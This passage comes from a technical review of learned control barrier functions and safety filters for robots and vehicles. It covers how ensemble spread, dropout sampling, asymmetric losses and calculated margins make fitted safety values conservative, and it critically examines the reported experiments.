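Validity can also stay high while many states are false-safe. The doomed cart that starts at p = 0.5 with v = −1 passes through eight states before it fails. Suppose a network scores all eight at 0.05 and the failed state below zero. All eight are then false-safe, but braking violates the barrier condition only at the last one. At the other seven, braking satisfies the condition because the next state's score is also 0.05.

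### What would be enough?

A deterministic machine that starts with ĥ(x₀) ≥ 0 never fails if three things hold:

- **No overestimates.** ĥ(x) ≤ h(x) at every state, where h is the exact rollout value of the fallback policy π.
- **Exact next states.** The filter evaluates ĥ at the state x′ that the action really leads to.
- **Reversion to π.** An action passes only if ĥ(x′) is at least zero and at least (1 − λ)ĥ(x). If no action passes, the filter applies π.

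The proof shows that the true rollout value never becomes negative. At the start, h(x₀) ≥ ĥ(x₀) ≥ 0. Now suppose h(xₖ) ≥ 0 at some step k. If the filter passes an action, then

h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ ĥ(xₖ₊₁) ≥ 0.

If the machine applies π instead, the rollout value cannot fall, so h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ h(xₖ) ≥ 0. Thus h(xₖ) ≥ 0 at every step, and the safety measure is never lower than h.

The next score must also be at least zero because, after a reversion, ĥ can be negative at a safe state. If ĥ(x) = −0.1 and λ = 0.5, the barrier condition alone would allow a next score of −0.05, which may belong to a doomed state.

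Reversion is just as important. Put the cart at p = 0.6 with v = −1, where the true score is 0.05, and let the network underestimate all three next states:

| Action | True next score | Fitted next score |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (speed up) | −0.16 | −0.17 |
| 0 (coast) | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| 1 (brake) | 0.05 | −0.20 |

No action passes, so a filter that then chose the action with the highest fitted score would coast, and the cart would arrive at p = 0.5 with v = −1, the doomed start. A filter that switches to full braking instead stops the cart at p = 0.05. Underestimates therefore only reduce performance if the filter has a fallback policy, but they can cause a crash if it doesn't.

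Jang and Xiao's conditions remove the need for a separate fallback. The learned function must stay at or below the safety measure and must itself satisfy a continuous-time version of the barrier condition, so an admissible action always exists inside the learned safe set. Jang and Xiao prove that such a function never exceeds the best achievable value at any state it scores as safe. They train their network toward these conditions but don't claim that it meets them everywhere.

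*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the filter has to predict the next state, the guaranteed margin shrinks at each step by the amount the learned score violates its recursive equation plus the amount the prediction error can change the score. If these add up to 0.02 per step, a margin of 1 falls to zero after 50 steps.

Oh and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the fitting errors from the other causes. They trained a fallback policy and a value network for a simulated car and built two filters. One filter relied on the network's value. The other simulated the requested action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car reached a safe stop within a fixed horizon.

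The car had two tasks, driving to a goal between pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall. In five training runs on each task, the simulating filter allowed no violations. The filter that relied on the network allowed some, which Oh and colleagues attribute to the network's approximation error, but fewer than occurred without a filter. The simulating filter had two advantages that a real machine may lack: a simulator identical to the test environment, and the certainty that a stopped car is safe. It also has to simulate a run at every control step, and Squires and colleagues fit a network to avoid that computation.

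## Does subtracting dropout or ensemble spread make the values safe?

A filter that can revert to its fallback policy is safe as long as the fitted value never exceeds the true rollout value. Training doesn't ensure this, but a designer can lower the network's outputs afterwards. Lowering them all by the same amount would exclude safe states even where the network is accurate. Squires and colleagues suggest lowering each output according to the network's uncertainty at that state, and also mention using a training loss that pushes values down instead. They say subtracting the uncertainty makes overestimates less likely but can't rule them out.

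### Several predictions for the same state

Disagreement between several predictions for the same state is one sign of uncertainty. An ensemble gets these predictions from several networks trained on the same task, each starting from different random weights and seeing the data in a different order. Their outputs are similar where training examples are dense, because all the networks have to fit the same labels, but can differ where examples are rare.

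Dropout sampling needs only one network. Dropout began as a training aid that switches off a random share of the network's units at every training step, so the remaining units learn to predict without them. Engineers normally switch all the units back on after training, but in dropout sampling they keep switching units off at random and run the network many times on the same state. Ataei and Dhiman explain in *DADEE* (2024) that each random choice of units in effect produces another network, so the passes resemble an ensemble.

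Both methods give M predictions ĥ₁(x), …, ĥ_M(x) for a state x. The designer computes their mean μ(x) and their standard deviation σ(x), the spread:

σ(x)² = [ (ĥ₁(x) − μ(x))² + … + (ĥ_M(x) − μ(x))² ] / (M − 1).

The filter then uses the cautious value

μ(x) − kσ(x),

where the designer chooses k, the number of standard deviations to subtract.

Suppose five networks score the cart's doomed start, p = 0.5 with v = −1, at 0.02, −0.06, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.03. The true value is −0.05. The mean is 0.01, so a filter using the mean would treat the start as safe. The spread is 0.042, and subtracting it once (k = 1) gives a cautious value of −0.03, so the start no longer counts as safe.

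If the predictions are normally distributed, an estimate of their spread σ from five predictions is typically off by about a third. With 50 dropout passes it is typically off by 10%, but the network has to run 50 times for each state that the filter considers.

### How much narrower the false-safe strip becomes

For the cart at v = −1, normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 produced a false-safe strip with an expected width of 0.04. Now suppose that σ is exactly right, so σ = 0.1 at every position. A position at distance d below the edge then passes only if the error is at least d + 0.1k. The expected width of the strip becomes

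∫ P(error ≥ d + 0.1k) dd, from d = 0 upwards, = 0.1 [ φ(k) − k(1 − Φ(k)) ],

where φ and Φ are again the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal distribution. On the other side of the edge, the strip of safe positions that the filter rejects widens to 0.1 [ φ(k) + kΦ(k) ].

| k | Doomed positions scored as safe | Safe positions scored as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.04 |
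| 1 | 0.0083 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.00085 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.00004 | 0.30 |

With k = 3, the false-safe strip is about a thousand times narrower than without subtraction, but the cart has to stay about 0.3 further from the line, which is more than half its stopping distance.

The result depends heavily on σ. If the networks agree so closely that σ is only a third of the true standard error, subtracting 3σ lowers the value by just 0.1. The strip is then 0.0083 wide, over 200 times as wide as the designer expects. Setting k to 9 would solve the problem, but the designer can't work that out from the spread alone.

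A spread is calibrated if it matches the size of the actual errors. For normal errors centred on zero, a calibrated cautious value is too high in 16% of cases with k = 1, 2.3% with k = 2 and 0.135% with k = 3. The designer can compare these percentages with how often the cautious value is too high in runs that the network did not train on.

### The aircraft experiment

Squires and colleagues made this comparison while enlarging the safe set of their two simulated aircraft over five rounds. The network had four layers of 1,024 units and trained for 10,000 epochs in each round. Dropout switched off half the units, and they computed σ from 50 forward passes and subtracted 3σ.

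On the validation data, 1 to 2.5% of the cautious values were still too high, which is 7 to 19 times the 0.135% that calibrated normal errors would give. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, 3σ would equal only 2.0 to 2.3 true standard deviations, making the spread about a quarter to a third too small. The same shortfall would make the cart's false-safe strip 0.0003 to 0.0009 wide instead of 0.00004. The subtraction still removed most overestimates, since about half of normal errors centred on zero would be too high without it.

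Most overestimates are harmless because they don't lift a negative value to zero or more, so the share of false-safe states is smaller than the share of overestimates. But an average over all states can hide a higher error rate near the edge of the safe set, where errors matter most. In later rounds, the training label can also be the old network's own output. If the team built the validation labels the same way, an overestimate from an earlier round would count as correct.

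Squires and colleagues also mapped the positions that the network scored as unsafe, with and without subtracting 3σ. The subtraction enlarged the unsafe region, especially beyond the 200-metre range of the training positions. The dropout passes disagreed more there, so unfamiliar positions often counted as unsafe. This is useful in a safety filter, even though many of the rejected positions were probably safe.

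For the collision test, the team started runs from states that the network scored at zero or more. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With filter | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Without filter | 8.9 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 9.0 |

The filter prevented about 95% of the collisions. Squires and colleagues don't give the number of test runs, and neither does *Barrier Functions and Model Free Safety* (Squires, 2021), the thesis that contains the same experiment. If each round had 1,000 runs, for example, the difference between 0.2% and 0.5% would be three collisions, which could easily be chance.

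It is also unclear whether the filter in these tests used the mean or the cautious value. The thesis says only that "the barrier function value of the first state is nonnegative". In its maps, the barrier function is the network's mean output and the version with 3σ subtracted is a variant, which suggests that the tests used the mean. If so, the collision rates are no evidence about the subtraction. Even if the tests used the cautious value, the team did not repeat them without the subtraction, so nobody can tell how many collisions it prevented. All the tests were in simulation, with random starts like those in the training data.

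### Errors that the networks share

To see what the spread can miss, split the error of each network i into a part b(x) that all the networks share and a part eᵢ(x) of its own:

ĥᵢ(x) − h(x) = b(x) + eᵢ(x).

The mean prediction is then off by the shared error b(x) plus the average of the individual errors. σ(x) depends only on differences between the networks, so b(x) cancels out of it. If the networks are 0.1 too high on average and their spread is 0.02, subtracting 3σ removes only 0.06, and the cautious value is still 0.04 too high.

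Wrong labels cause errors that all the networks share. If the simulator stops after five steps, the cart's doomed start gets the label 0.10, and every network learns a value close to 0.10. The more such runs the designer adds, the more closely the networks agree on the wrong value and the less difference k makes. Networks of the same design may also make similar mistakes with correct labels, for instance by smoothing over the same crease in the true value. Dropout passes have even more in common, because they all come from one training run.

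If the five networks' errors were fully independent, their average would have a standard error of σ/√5, so subtracting σ once would subtract about 2.2 standard errors. The spread can therefore overstate the error of the mean in one state and understate it in another, and a single multiplier k can't correct both.

The spread also doesn't measure randomness in the machine. In the earlier cart example, the cart starts at p = 0.6 with v = −1, and its brakes work at half strength in one run out of 20. The label is 0.05 with good brakes and −0.45 with weak ones. With enough runs, all the networks learn the average of 0.025 and their spread approaches zero. But the labels still have a standard deviation of 0.11, and one run in 20 still ends in failure.

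Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data could remove, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the system or its sensors. *Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a filter that checks for each separately. At every control step, the filter considers several settings of the barrier function's parameters, and an ensemble of networks predicts how dangerous each would be. The filter discards settings on which the networks disagree too much and uses a separate threshold to discard those whose worst likely outcomes are too bad. It then picks the least restrictive remaining setting.

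### Comparing the spread with known errors

Ataei and Dhiman tested several ways of estimating uncertainty on a problem where they knew the right answer. They drew 513 points from the curve x³/5 − x and added random noise of up to 0.5 in either direction. The points covered two stretches of the x-axis, with a gap between them. They tested the predictions on these stretches, in the gap, and beyond the ends.

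They compared plain ensembles and dropout sampling with two less common methods. In an anchored ensemble, each network has its own random set of weights, its anchor, and training penalises it for moving away from them. Where no data pull the networks together, they stay near their different anchors and continue to disagree. The other method, direct estimation, trains a second network to predict the squared error of the first. The team's own method, DADEE, adds the two:

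σ(x)² = predicted squared error at x + variance of the anchored ensemble at x.

The table gives the calibration error. If a method's uncertainty implies that 60% of the true values lie within a range but only 20% do, the gap is 0.4. The calibration error is the root mean square of such gaps over all percentages, so zero is perfect.

| Method | Near the training data | Away from the training data |
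|---|---|---|
| Dropout sampling, 5 passes | 0.285 | 0.510 |
| Plain ensemble, 5 networks | 0.544 | 0.474 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.491 | 0.196 |
| Direct estimation | 0.067 | 0.238 |
| DADEE | 0.066 | 0.080 |

Near the data, all the methods based on disagreement did badly. The networks were trained on so many points that they fitted nearly the same curve, even though the data were still noisy. With more data, the spread between networks shrank towards zero, while direct estimates of the noise approached its true size.

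Ataei and Dhiman conclude that methods based on disagreement are accurate only away from the training data. Their figures support this for the anchored ensemble but not for dropout sampling or the plain ensemble, which also had large errors away from the data. Squires and colleagues used dropout with ten times as many passes and a much larger network, so these figures may not carry over to the aircraft. The curve is also a harsh test because noise was deliberately added to the data. A deterministic simulator produces labels without noise, so there would be less error near the data for disagreement to miss.

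For the cart with unreliable brakes, direct estimation would help. The second network would learn that the labels typically lie 0.11 from their average, and with k = 1 the cautious value would drop from 0.025 to about −0.08. But direct estimation compares predictions with labels, so it can't detect that the labels are wrong. DADEE also measures the errors on the examples that the ensemble trained on, so the errors would be too small if the networks had memorised those examples.

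A Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, had an error of 0.069 near the data, matching DADEE, and 0.152 away from it, lower than all the other methods. But its computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples, which makes it unattractive for 50,000 runs.

### A robot that learns while it drives

The same study then tested the methods in a safety filter. A simulated Husky, a wheeled robot, had to circle a couch without hitting it or the walls. The robot learned how it moves from data it collected along the way, while the researchers wrote the barrier functions by hand. The uncertainty was therefore in the robot's motion, not in the barrier functions' values.

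The filter required the barrier condition to hold with a chosen probability. If the errors are normally distributed, this is the same as subtracting kσ from the predicted result, where the probability determines k. A probability of 90% corresponds to k = 1.28, and the k = 3 used in the aircraft experiment corresponds to 99.865%.

The robot drove 20 laps for each setting. The table gives the percentage of steps that failed among those where the filter's constraints were active. Without any allowance for uncertainty, 24.2% of these steps failed.

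| Required probability | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding k | 0 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| Dropout sampling | 8.9 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Anchored ensemble | 5.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Direct estimation | 21.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| DADEE | 4.4 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

In the first column, at 50%, the filter subtracts nothing, yet three of the four methods failed far less often than the filter that ignored uncertainty, which had a 24.2% failure rate. A likely reason is that these three average several predictions, which makes the mean more accurate. Direct estimation, which uses a single network for its predictions, improved little. Part of the benefit of an ensemble may therefore come from its mean rather than its spread.

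Subtracting more of the spread reduced failures further for three of the methods. The anchored ensemble's failure rate fell from 5.8% to 0.4%. With dropout sampling, raising k from 0.25 to 1.28 made almost no difference. The dropout passes may have given similar values in the steps that failed, in which case a larger k would hardly have changed the cautious result.

Every method stayed below the permitted failure rate, which was 10% in the last column. Ataei and Dhiman take this as a sign that the filter is overly cautious. They report no margins of error, and the difference between 0.3% and 0.4% is too small to rank DADEE above the anchored ensemble. The theorem behind the filter covers only a single time step and assumes the uncertainty estimate is correct.

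### When caution leaves no admissible action

With exact rollout values, the fallback policy's action always satisfies the barrier condition inside the safe set. This can fail with cautious values, because the spread can grow from one state to the next. Suppose the cart is at p = 0.6 with v = −0.8, where its true score is 0.24, and the network's mean is exactly right. Full braking keeps the true score at 0.24. But if the spread is 0.02 now and 0.06 in the next state, the cautious value with k = 3 falls from 0.18 to 0.06. At a filter rate of 0.5, the next score must be at least 0.09, so the filter rejects full braking.

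A large spread in the present state has the opposite effect, because the condition requires the next score to reach a fraction of the present one. If the spread is 0.06 now, the present cautious value is 0.06 and the next need only reach 0.03. Speeding up leads to a state with a true score of 0.07. If the spread there is 0.01, its cautious value is 0.04 and the action passes. With exact values, the action would have failed, because the next score would have had to reach 0.12. The cart is still safe, but it approaches the edge faster than the designer intended.

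Dropout also makes the spread jump randomly, because every evaluation switches off different units. Ataei and Dhiman found that dropout sampling was among the methods whose uncertainty changed most when the input changed slightly. They reduced the problem by choosing the units once and using the same choices for every state. The same fix makes sense for a filter that compares the scores of successive states.

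If no action passes, a filter with a fallback policy can revert to it, as the safety proof requires. Ataei and Dhiman instead retrain the model on the same data and, if that doesn't help, scale the uncertainty down until some action passes. They note that the problem can arise where data are scarce, so their filter may reduce its safety margin in the states it has the least data on.

### Averaging the most pessimistic networks

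A designer can ignore the optimistic members of an ensemble instead of choosing k. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained five networks to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, would stay upright over a short horizon. They averaged only the lowest 40% of the predictions, which is the lowest two of the five. Statisticians call an average over the worst part of a distribution the conditional value at risk.

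Averaging the lowest two of five predictions is like subtracting kσ from the mean with a moderate k. For normally distributed predictions, that average lies 0.83σ below the mean on average, so the rule is about as cautious as k = 0.83. It also has the same weakness as subtracting kσ, because if all five networks overestimate the value, so do the lowest two.

Ju and colleagues compared their predictor with an earlier one, SafeFall, while pushing the robot at random. Both predictors had to classify each episode by its last five steps.

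| | Flat ground, ensemble | Flat ground, SafeFall | Rough ground, ensemble | Rough ground, SafeFall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes called safe | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes called unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Warning before a failure, in steps | 30.0 | 12.1 | 24.8 | 16.8 |

At 50 steps per second, the ensemble gave about 0.6 seconds of warning on flat ground, compared with 0.24 for SafeFall. It missed fewer failures on both flat and rough ground but raised several times as many false alarms. The networks had trained only on flat ground, and the ensemble missed a larger share of failures on rough ground, which shows that the pessimistic average did not fully make up for unfamiliar conditions.

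It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the ensemble, because the two predictors also differ in their labels and training losses. Ju and colleagues also drew 80% of each training batch from unsafe examples, which by itself makes a network more pessimistic. The natural comparison would have been a single network trained the same way. The paper also reports 62% accuracy for the ensemble on flat ground, which is puzzling because the error rates in its table imply at least 84%.

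The spread has a second use in their filter, and it works in the opposite direction. If the requested action u₀ misses the safety constraint by an amount c, the filter changes it to

u₀ + c a / (‖a‖² + σ²/w),

where a is the direction in action space that raises the score fastest, with a length that measures how strongly the action affects the score, and w is a fixed weight of 1,000. A larger σ makes the correction smaller. Ju and colleagues want the filter to tolerate a larger violation when its networks are unsure. This avoids violent corrections based on an unreliable score, but it also makes the filter more lenient where the robot may be in the greatest danger.

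With w = 1,000 the effect is often small. When σ is 0.3, the correction shrinks by less than 1% if a has length 0.1, but by almost half if a has length 0.01, meaning that the action hardly affects the score. In simulation, the complete system kept the robot upright more often than the same learning method without a filter or with a conventional learned barrier function. The team has not tried it on a real robot.

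### Taking the worst cost estimate

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* relies on the single most pessimistic network. The method scores an action by whether the agent can afford it. Four networks estimate the total cost that will follow the action, and the filter subtracts the highest estimate from the agent's remaining safety budget:

score = remaining budget − max{ Q₁, Q₂, Q₃, Q₄ }.

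The highest of four normally distributed predictions lies on average 1.03σ above the mean, so the rule is about as cautious as k = 1. Matching k = 3 this way would take more than 400 networks. The filter makes the agent less likely to choose actions with a negative score but doesn't forbid them.

Adding the filter cut the agent's average cost per episode from 1.66 to 0.87 in a simulated dark room and from 1.34 to 0.34 for a simulated four-legged "ant". The agent also earned more reward in both tasks. For a simulated running "cheetah", the filter cut the cost from 1.84 to 0.35 but also cut the reward by 39%. The paper suggests that poor predictions of the next state made the filter too cautious there.

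These results show the effect of the whole filter. To isolate the effect of the pessimism, the paper also compares the highest of the four estimates with their mean. A step passes if the estimate for its action is at least the cost of the next step plus the discounted estimate for everything after it. The table gives the percentage of steps that passed.

| Task | Mean of four estimates | Highest estimate |
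|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 66.7 | 72.2 |
| Point robot | 93.2 | 89.8 |
| Car | 78.6 | 89.8 |
| Cheetah | 72.8 | 70.5 |
| Ant | 88.6 | 89.9 |

The highest estimate did better in three tasks and slightly worse in two. It can do worse because pessimism raises both sides of the comparison, the estimate for the present action and the future cost that this estimate has to cover. A cautious barrier value has the same problem when the spread grows from one state to the next. Beyond the next step, the test compares the networks' estimates with one another rather than with costs the agent incurred, so four networks that share an error can still pass it.

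## What other ways are there to build in caution?

Subtracting a spread lowers a network's scores after training. A designer can also build in caution during training by changing how the loss treats overestimates or states that the data don't cover. If the designer knows how large the errors can get, they can calculate how much margin the filter needs.

### Penalising overestimates more heavily

Ordinary squared error treats overestimates and underestimates alike. An asymmetric loss multiplies the squared error by a weight w whenever the estimate is too high.

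Suppose a network is too coarse to distinguish five positions of the cart at v = −1, so it gives all five the same score c.

| Position | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

With ordinary squared error, c is the average of the true values, 0.05, and the doomed start at 0.50 counts as safe. With the asymmetric loss, the best c is the one at which w times the total overestimate equals the total underestimate. For w = 9, only the first position is overestimated:

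9(c + 0.05) = (0 − c) + (0.05 − c) + (0.10 − c) + (0.15 − c), so c ≈ −0.012.

With any weight above 6, the start from which the cart cannot stop in time no longer counts as safe, but the other four positions are also wrongly classed as unsafe.

Statisticians call such a balance point an expectile, and *The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization* (2026) defines it by the same condition. Its level τ is the share of the total weight given to underestimates, which here is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. A level of 0.5 gives the ordinary average.

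The loss also accounts for randomness, which the spread of an ensemble does not measure. In the earlier example of the cart with unreliable brakes, a risky start counted as safe because its average label was 0.025. With w = 9, the fitted value is −0.11, so the start counts as unsafe. But large margins require extreme weights. If the labels are normally distributed around the fit, w = 9 lowers the fit by 0.86 standard deviations, and lowering it by three would take a weight of about 7,850.

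If the network can match every label exactly, the weight changes nothing, because there are no errors to penalise. It therefore can't correct labels that are too high. It also has no direct effect on states without labels.

Other learning methods use the same idea. *Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions* (2025) fits a barrier function to states labelled safe or unsafe, and penalizes classifying an unsafe state as safe more heavily than classifying a safe state as unsafe. In reinforcement learning, picking the best-scoring action pushes the training targets up. To counter this, *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) mixes the usual target with an expectile that serves as a lower bound.

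### Lowering scores outside the data

Tabbara and Sibai want low scores in the places where a fixed set of recordings has no labels. They train a barrier function to be positive at recorded safe states and negative at recorded unsafe ones, and to satisfy the barrier condition. For every recorded safe state, they also draw random actions and let a learned model predict the next states x′₁, x′₂ and so on. They then add to the loss a multiple of

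t ln( exp(ĥ(x′₁)/t) + exp(ĥ(x′₂)/t) + … ).

This is a soft maximum, a smooth approximation of the highest score, and the temperature t sets how smooth it is. Training reduces it by lowering all the scores in the sum, the highest ones most. If three next states score 0.9, 0.2 and −0.4 and t is 0.7, the first receives 66% of the downward push, the second 24% and the third 10%. The other parts of the loss hold scores up only near recorded safe states, so scores far from the data fall.

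The term comes from conservative Q-learning, a 2020 method for learning a task from recordings. It lowers the scores of actions that are missing from the recordings, because no data can correct an overestimate of them. Its loss is the soft maximum minus the score of the recorded action, so training can also reduce the loss by raising the recorded score. In a barrier function, this could raise a doomed state's value above zero. Tabbara and Sibai therefore block training from changing the subtracted score. When they removed the block in a navigation task with camera images, the average share of runs with a collision rose from 1.3% to 46.7%.

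The tests covered two navigation tasks, one with known positions and one with camera images, and two simulated robots, Swimmer and Hopper, that had to move fast without breaking a speed limit. The baselines were the same barrier function without the extra term and an earlier method, iDBF, which learns to imitate the recorded controller and labels a state unsafe if only actions that are unlikely under that imitation lead there. In the table below, the navigation rows are averages over two controllers that imitate the recordings, and the other rows are averages over five controllers.

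| Task | No filter | Without the term | With the term | iDBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, runs with a collision | 14% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Camera navigation, runs with a collision | 29% | 11% | 0% | 12% |
| Swimmer, unsafe steps per run | 30 | 47 | 12 | 102 |
| Hopper, unsafe steps per run | 15 | 8 | 6 | 45 |

The extra term made no difference in the easy navigation task but made a large difference with camera images and in Swimmer, where the ordinary learned filter was worse than no filter. It reduced task performance only slightly. With camera images, the controllers reached the goal in 90% of runs instead of 95%, and the average reward fell by about 6% in Swimmer and 3% in Hopper.

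These results are weaker evidence about strict safety. Following the benchmark's convention, Tabbara and Sibai call a Swimmer or Hopper controller safe if it averages fewer than 20 unsafe steps per run, whereas a valid barrier function would allow none in runs that start inside its safe set. For these two robots, they also report each model's results at its best settings and best stage of training, which may overstate performance, and they offer no formal guarantee.

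Labeling states more cautiously does not always help. When Tabbara and Sibai marked every state reached by a random action as unsafe, Swimmer spent 138 steps per run above its speed limit. Many of the marked states were close to recorded safe ones, so the network was trained on contradictory labels.

In *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025) label doubtful states more selectively. If a recorded run ends in a collision, its last state is certainly unsafe, but the nine states before it might be safe. Their method labels one of these earlier states safe only if the best action it can find leads to a next state that scores above zero and resembles the training data. It judges resemblance with two classifiers, one strict and one lenient, and treats a state as unfamiliar if they disagree.

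Yu and colleagues trained the method on 40 minutes of manual driving and tested it on a real wheeled robot among pedestrians. It succeeded in 28 of 30 runs, compared with 14 for a standard learned barrier function and 26 for an ordinary navigation program. All the failures involved pedestrians who moved in ways absent from the training data. The comparison with the standard method doesn't isolate the effect of cautious labels, because they also enforced the barrier condition for the safest action instead of the driver's action. Their method also uses the robot's equations of motion.

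### Learning only from recorded actions

V-OCBF, the method of Tayal and colleagues, avoids unreliable scores by training only on the outcomes of recorded actions. For each recorded transition from x to x′, the network is trained toward the discounted one-step target, computed from ρ(x) and ĥ(x′). Ideally, the target would use the best next state that any action could reach, but each transition records only one next state. If the network learned the average target, it would score as lost any state where the recorded controllers usually chose the wrong action.

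Tayal and colleagues therefore use an asymmetric loss that works in the opposite direction to the cautious one. It penalises underestimates more, which pulls the fitted value towards the best outcome in the data. Put the cart at p = 0.6 with v = −1, and suppose the recordings contain speeding up, coasting and braking equally often. The next states truly score −0.16, −0.05 and 0.05. Leaving out the discount, the fitted value depends on the expectile level as follows:

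| Level τ | 0.5 (average) | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | −0.053 | 0.022 | 0.047 |

The correct value is 0.05, since braking saves the cart. The average would wrongly reject this state, while the higher levels accept it.

This only works if good outcomes come from good actions, because the loss can't distinguish a good action from good luck. With the unreliable brakes, a level of 0.9 gives braking from this start a value of 0.047, although braking fails in one run out of 20. Tayal and colleagues warn of this problem and found signs of it on Hopper, where raising the level from 0.9 to 0.99 increased the average cost of violations from 0 to 0.27 and cut the reward by about a third.

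The filter calculates how each action would change the score from the slope of ĥ and a model of the motion fitted to the same recordings. Tayal and colleagues don't use this model in training because it would have to predict the results of actions that the data don't contain, and its errors would enter the targets. When the filter runs, the model only has to predict how the current state is about to change. But the filter can still choose unrecorded actions, so the model's errors can still affect it.

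They tested where the model does the most harm. Their simulated car drives at a fixed speed and must steer around a circular obstacle.

| Where the learned model is used | Safe runs |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (the filter uses the true equations) | 99.5% |
| In the filter only | 98.3% |
| In training and in the filter | 94.6% |

The filter still kept 96.3% of runs safe when its model had only a quarter of the usual training. If no action satisfies the barrier condition, the filter may violate it at a penalty, but the violations stayed close to zero in the experiments.

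Tayal and colleagues also compared V-OCBF with other methods on the car. The recordings came from random steering, and the nominal controller imitated them. The last column gives the share of all starting states from which each method kept the car safe in simulation.

| Method | Safe runs | Safe starting states |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 48.9% | 42.5% |
| Ordinary learned barrier function | 92.5% | 81.9% |
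| iDBF | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Conservative barrier function | 93.6% | 90.9% |
| V-OCBF | 98.3% | 92.6% |

The V-OCBF paper criticises conservative barrier functions for substantially underestimating the true safe region. Its own figures hardly support this, since the conservative function came within two percentage points of V-OCBF on safe starting states. The reported 98.3% also matches the paper's result for a level of 0.99, although the paper says its main experiments used 0.9, for which it lists 97.7%.

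V-OCBF had the fewest violations on five simulated robots with speed limits. It also kept a boat clear of obstacles in a river current in 97.6% of runs, compared with 88.4% for the next best method. Tayal and colleagues stress that nobody has verified the learned function, so the evidence for its safety is still only empirical.

MoViL, the method in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), also learns from recorded transitions but needs no dynamics model in the filter. It starts with the set of all states that have not failed and shrinks it in rounds. In each round, a network estimates what share of the recorded actions at a state lead into the current set. A state stays in the set if this share is at least a threshold p_min, or if a recorded run stayed safe for long enough after it. Two more networks then learn which actions lead into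 the final set, and the filter uses the lower of their scores.

The threshold controls how cautious the method is, and a theorem gives a way to set it. The theorem assumes that the machine is deterministic and that the network overestimates the share of recorded actions leading into the set by at most ε₊ and underestimates it by at most ε₋. No action leads from a doomed state into a correct set, so the true share there is zero and the estimate is at most ε₊. A threshold above ε₊ therefore keeps out every doomed state. With both errors at most 0.05 and a threshold of 0.1, the method also keeps any region in which at least 15% of the recorded actions at each state stay inside. But it can lose a safe state if only 3% of the actions recorded there would keep the machine safe. The theorem covers the sets of states but not the networks that judge actions. On 17 benchmark tasks, MoViL had the lowest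 average cost of the methods compared and met the cost limit on every task.

### A margin calculated from the error

He and colleagues prove how much margin is enough for the state-action barrier function they learn from an expert controller. Exact training would satisfy two requirements that link Q to q, the function that scores states. Now suppose that each requirement can fail by up to ε:

Q(x, expert's action) ≥ β q(x) − ε
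q(x′) ≥ Q(x, u) − ε for every action u.

The ordinary rule, Q(x, u) ≥ 0, can now leave the filter with no allowed action. At a state with q(x) = 0, the expert's action is safe but may score −ε, in which case the filter would reject it and perhaps every other action too. The filter therefore has to accept slightly negative scores, which lets q fall slightly below zero.

To find how far, let −m be the lowest q that the machine may reach. At that point the expert's action scores at least −βm − ε, so the filter must admit scores down to that level. An action that just passes leads to a next state with q at least −βm − 2ε. For the machine to stay at or above −m, we need

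m = βm + 2ε, which gives m = 2ε/(1 − β).

The theorem relaxes the filter's limit from zero to −(βm + ε) = −(1 + β)ε/(1 − β), where m = 2ε/(1 − β). Since q can now fall to −m, training has to tighten its constraint by m, keeping q(x) at or below ρ(x) − m at every state. The safety measure ρ is then still at least zero when q reaches −m. Under these conditions, a machine that starts with q of at least −m never fails, and the filter always has an admissible action.

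In their study of a simulated car among four obstacles, He and colleagues used β = 0.1 and found that the requirements held with ε = 0.083 at all the training samples:

tightening: 2 × 0.083 / 0.9 = 0.184
relaxation: 1.1 × 0.083 / 0.9 = 0.101.

The constraint was tightened by 0.2 during training, which is enough. The relaxation undoes part of this tightening. The difference between the two is always exactly ε, so if the networks were exact, the machine would still keep its safety measure at 0.083 or more.

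The safety measure in this study also includes the speed limits of 0 and 1, so a tightening of 0.2 leaves only speeds between 0.2 and 0.8. With the relaxed filter, the range would widen to about 0.1 to 0.9. Around an obstacle with a radius of 0.5, for example, the 0.2 tightening adds a clearance of 0.17 rather than 0.2, because the measure uses squared distances.

The size of the margin depends strongly on β. When the score is below zero, the first requirement makes the expert's action bring it back towards zero, and a smaller β makes this recovery faster. With the same ε, the constraint must be tightened by 0.33 if β is 0.5 and by 1.66 if β is 0.9. The speed limits keep the car's safety measure from exceeding 0.5, so no state would satisfy the tightened constraint if β were above about 0.67.

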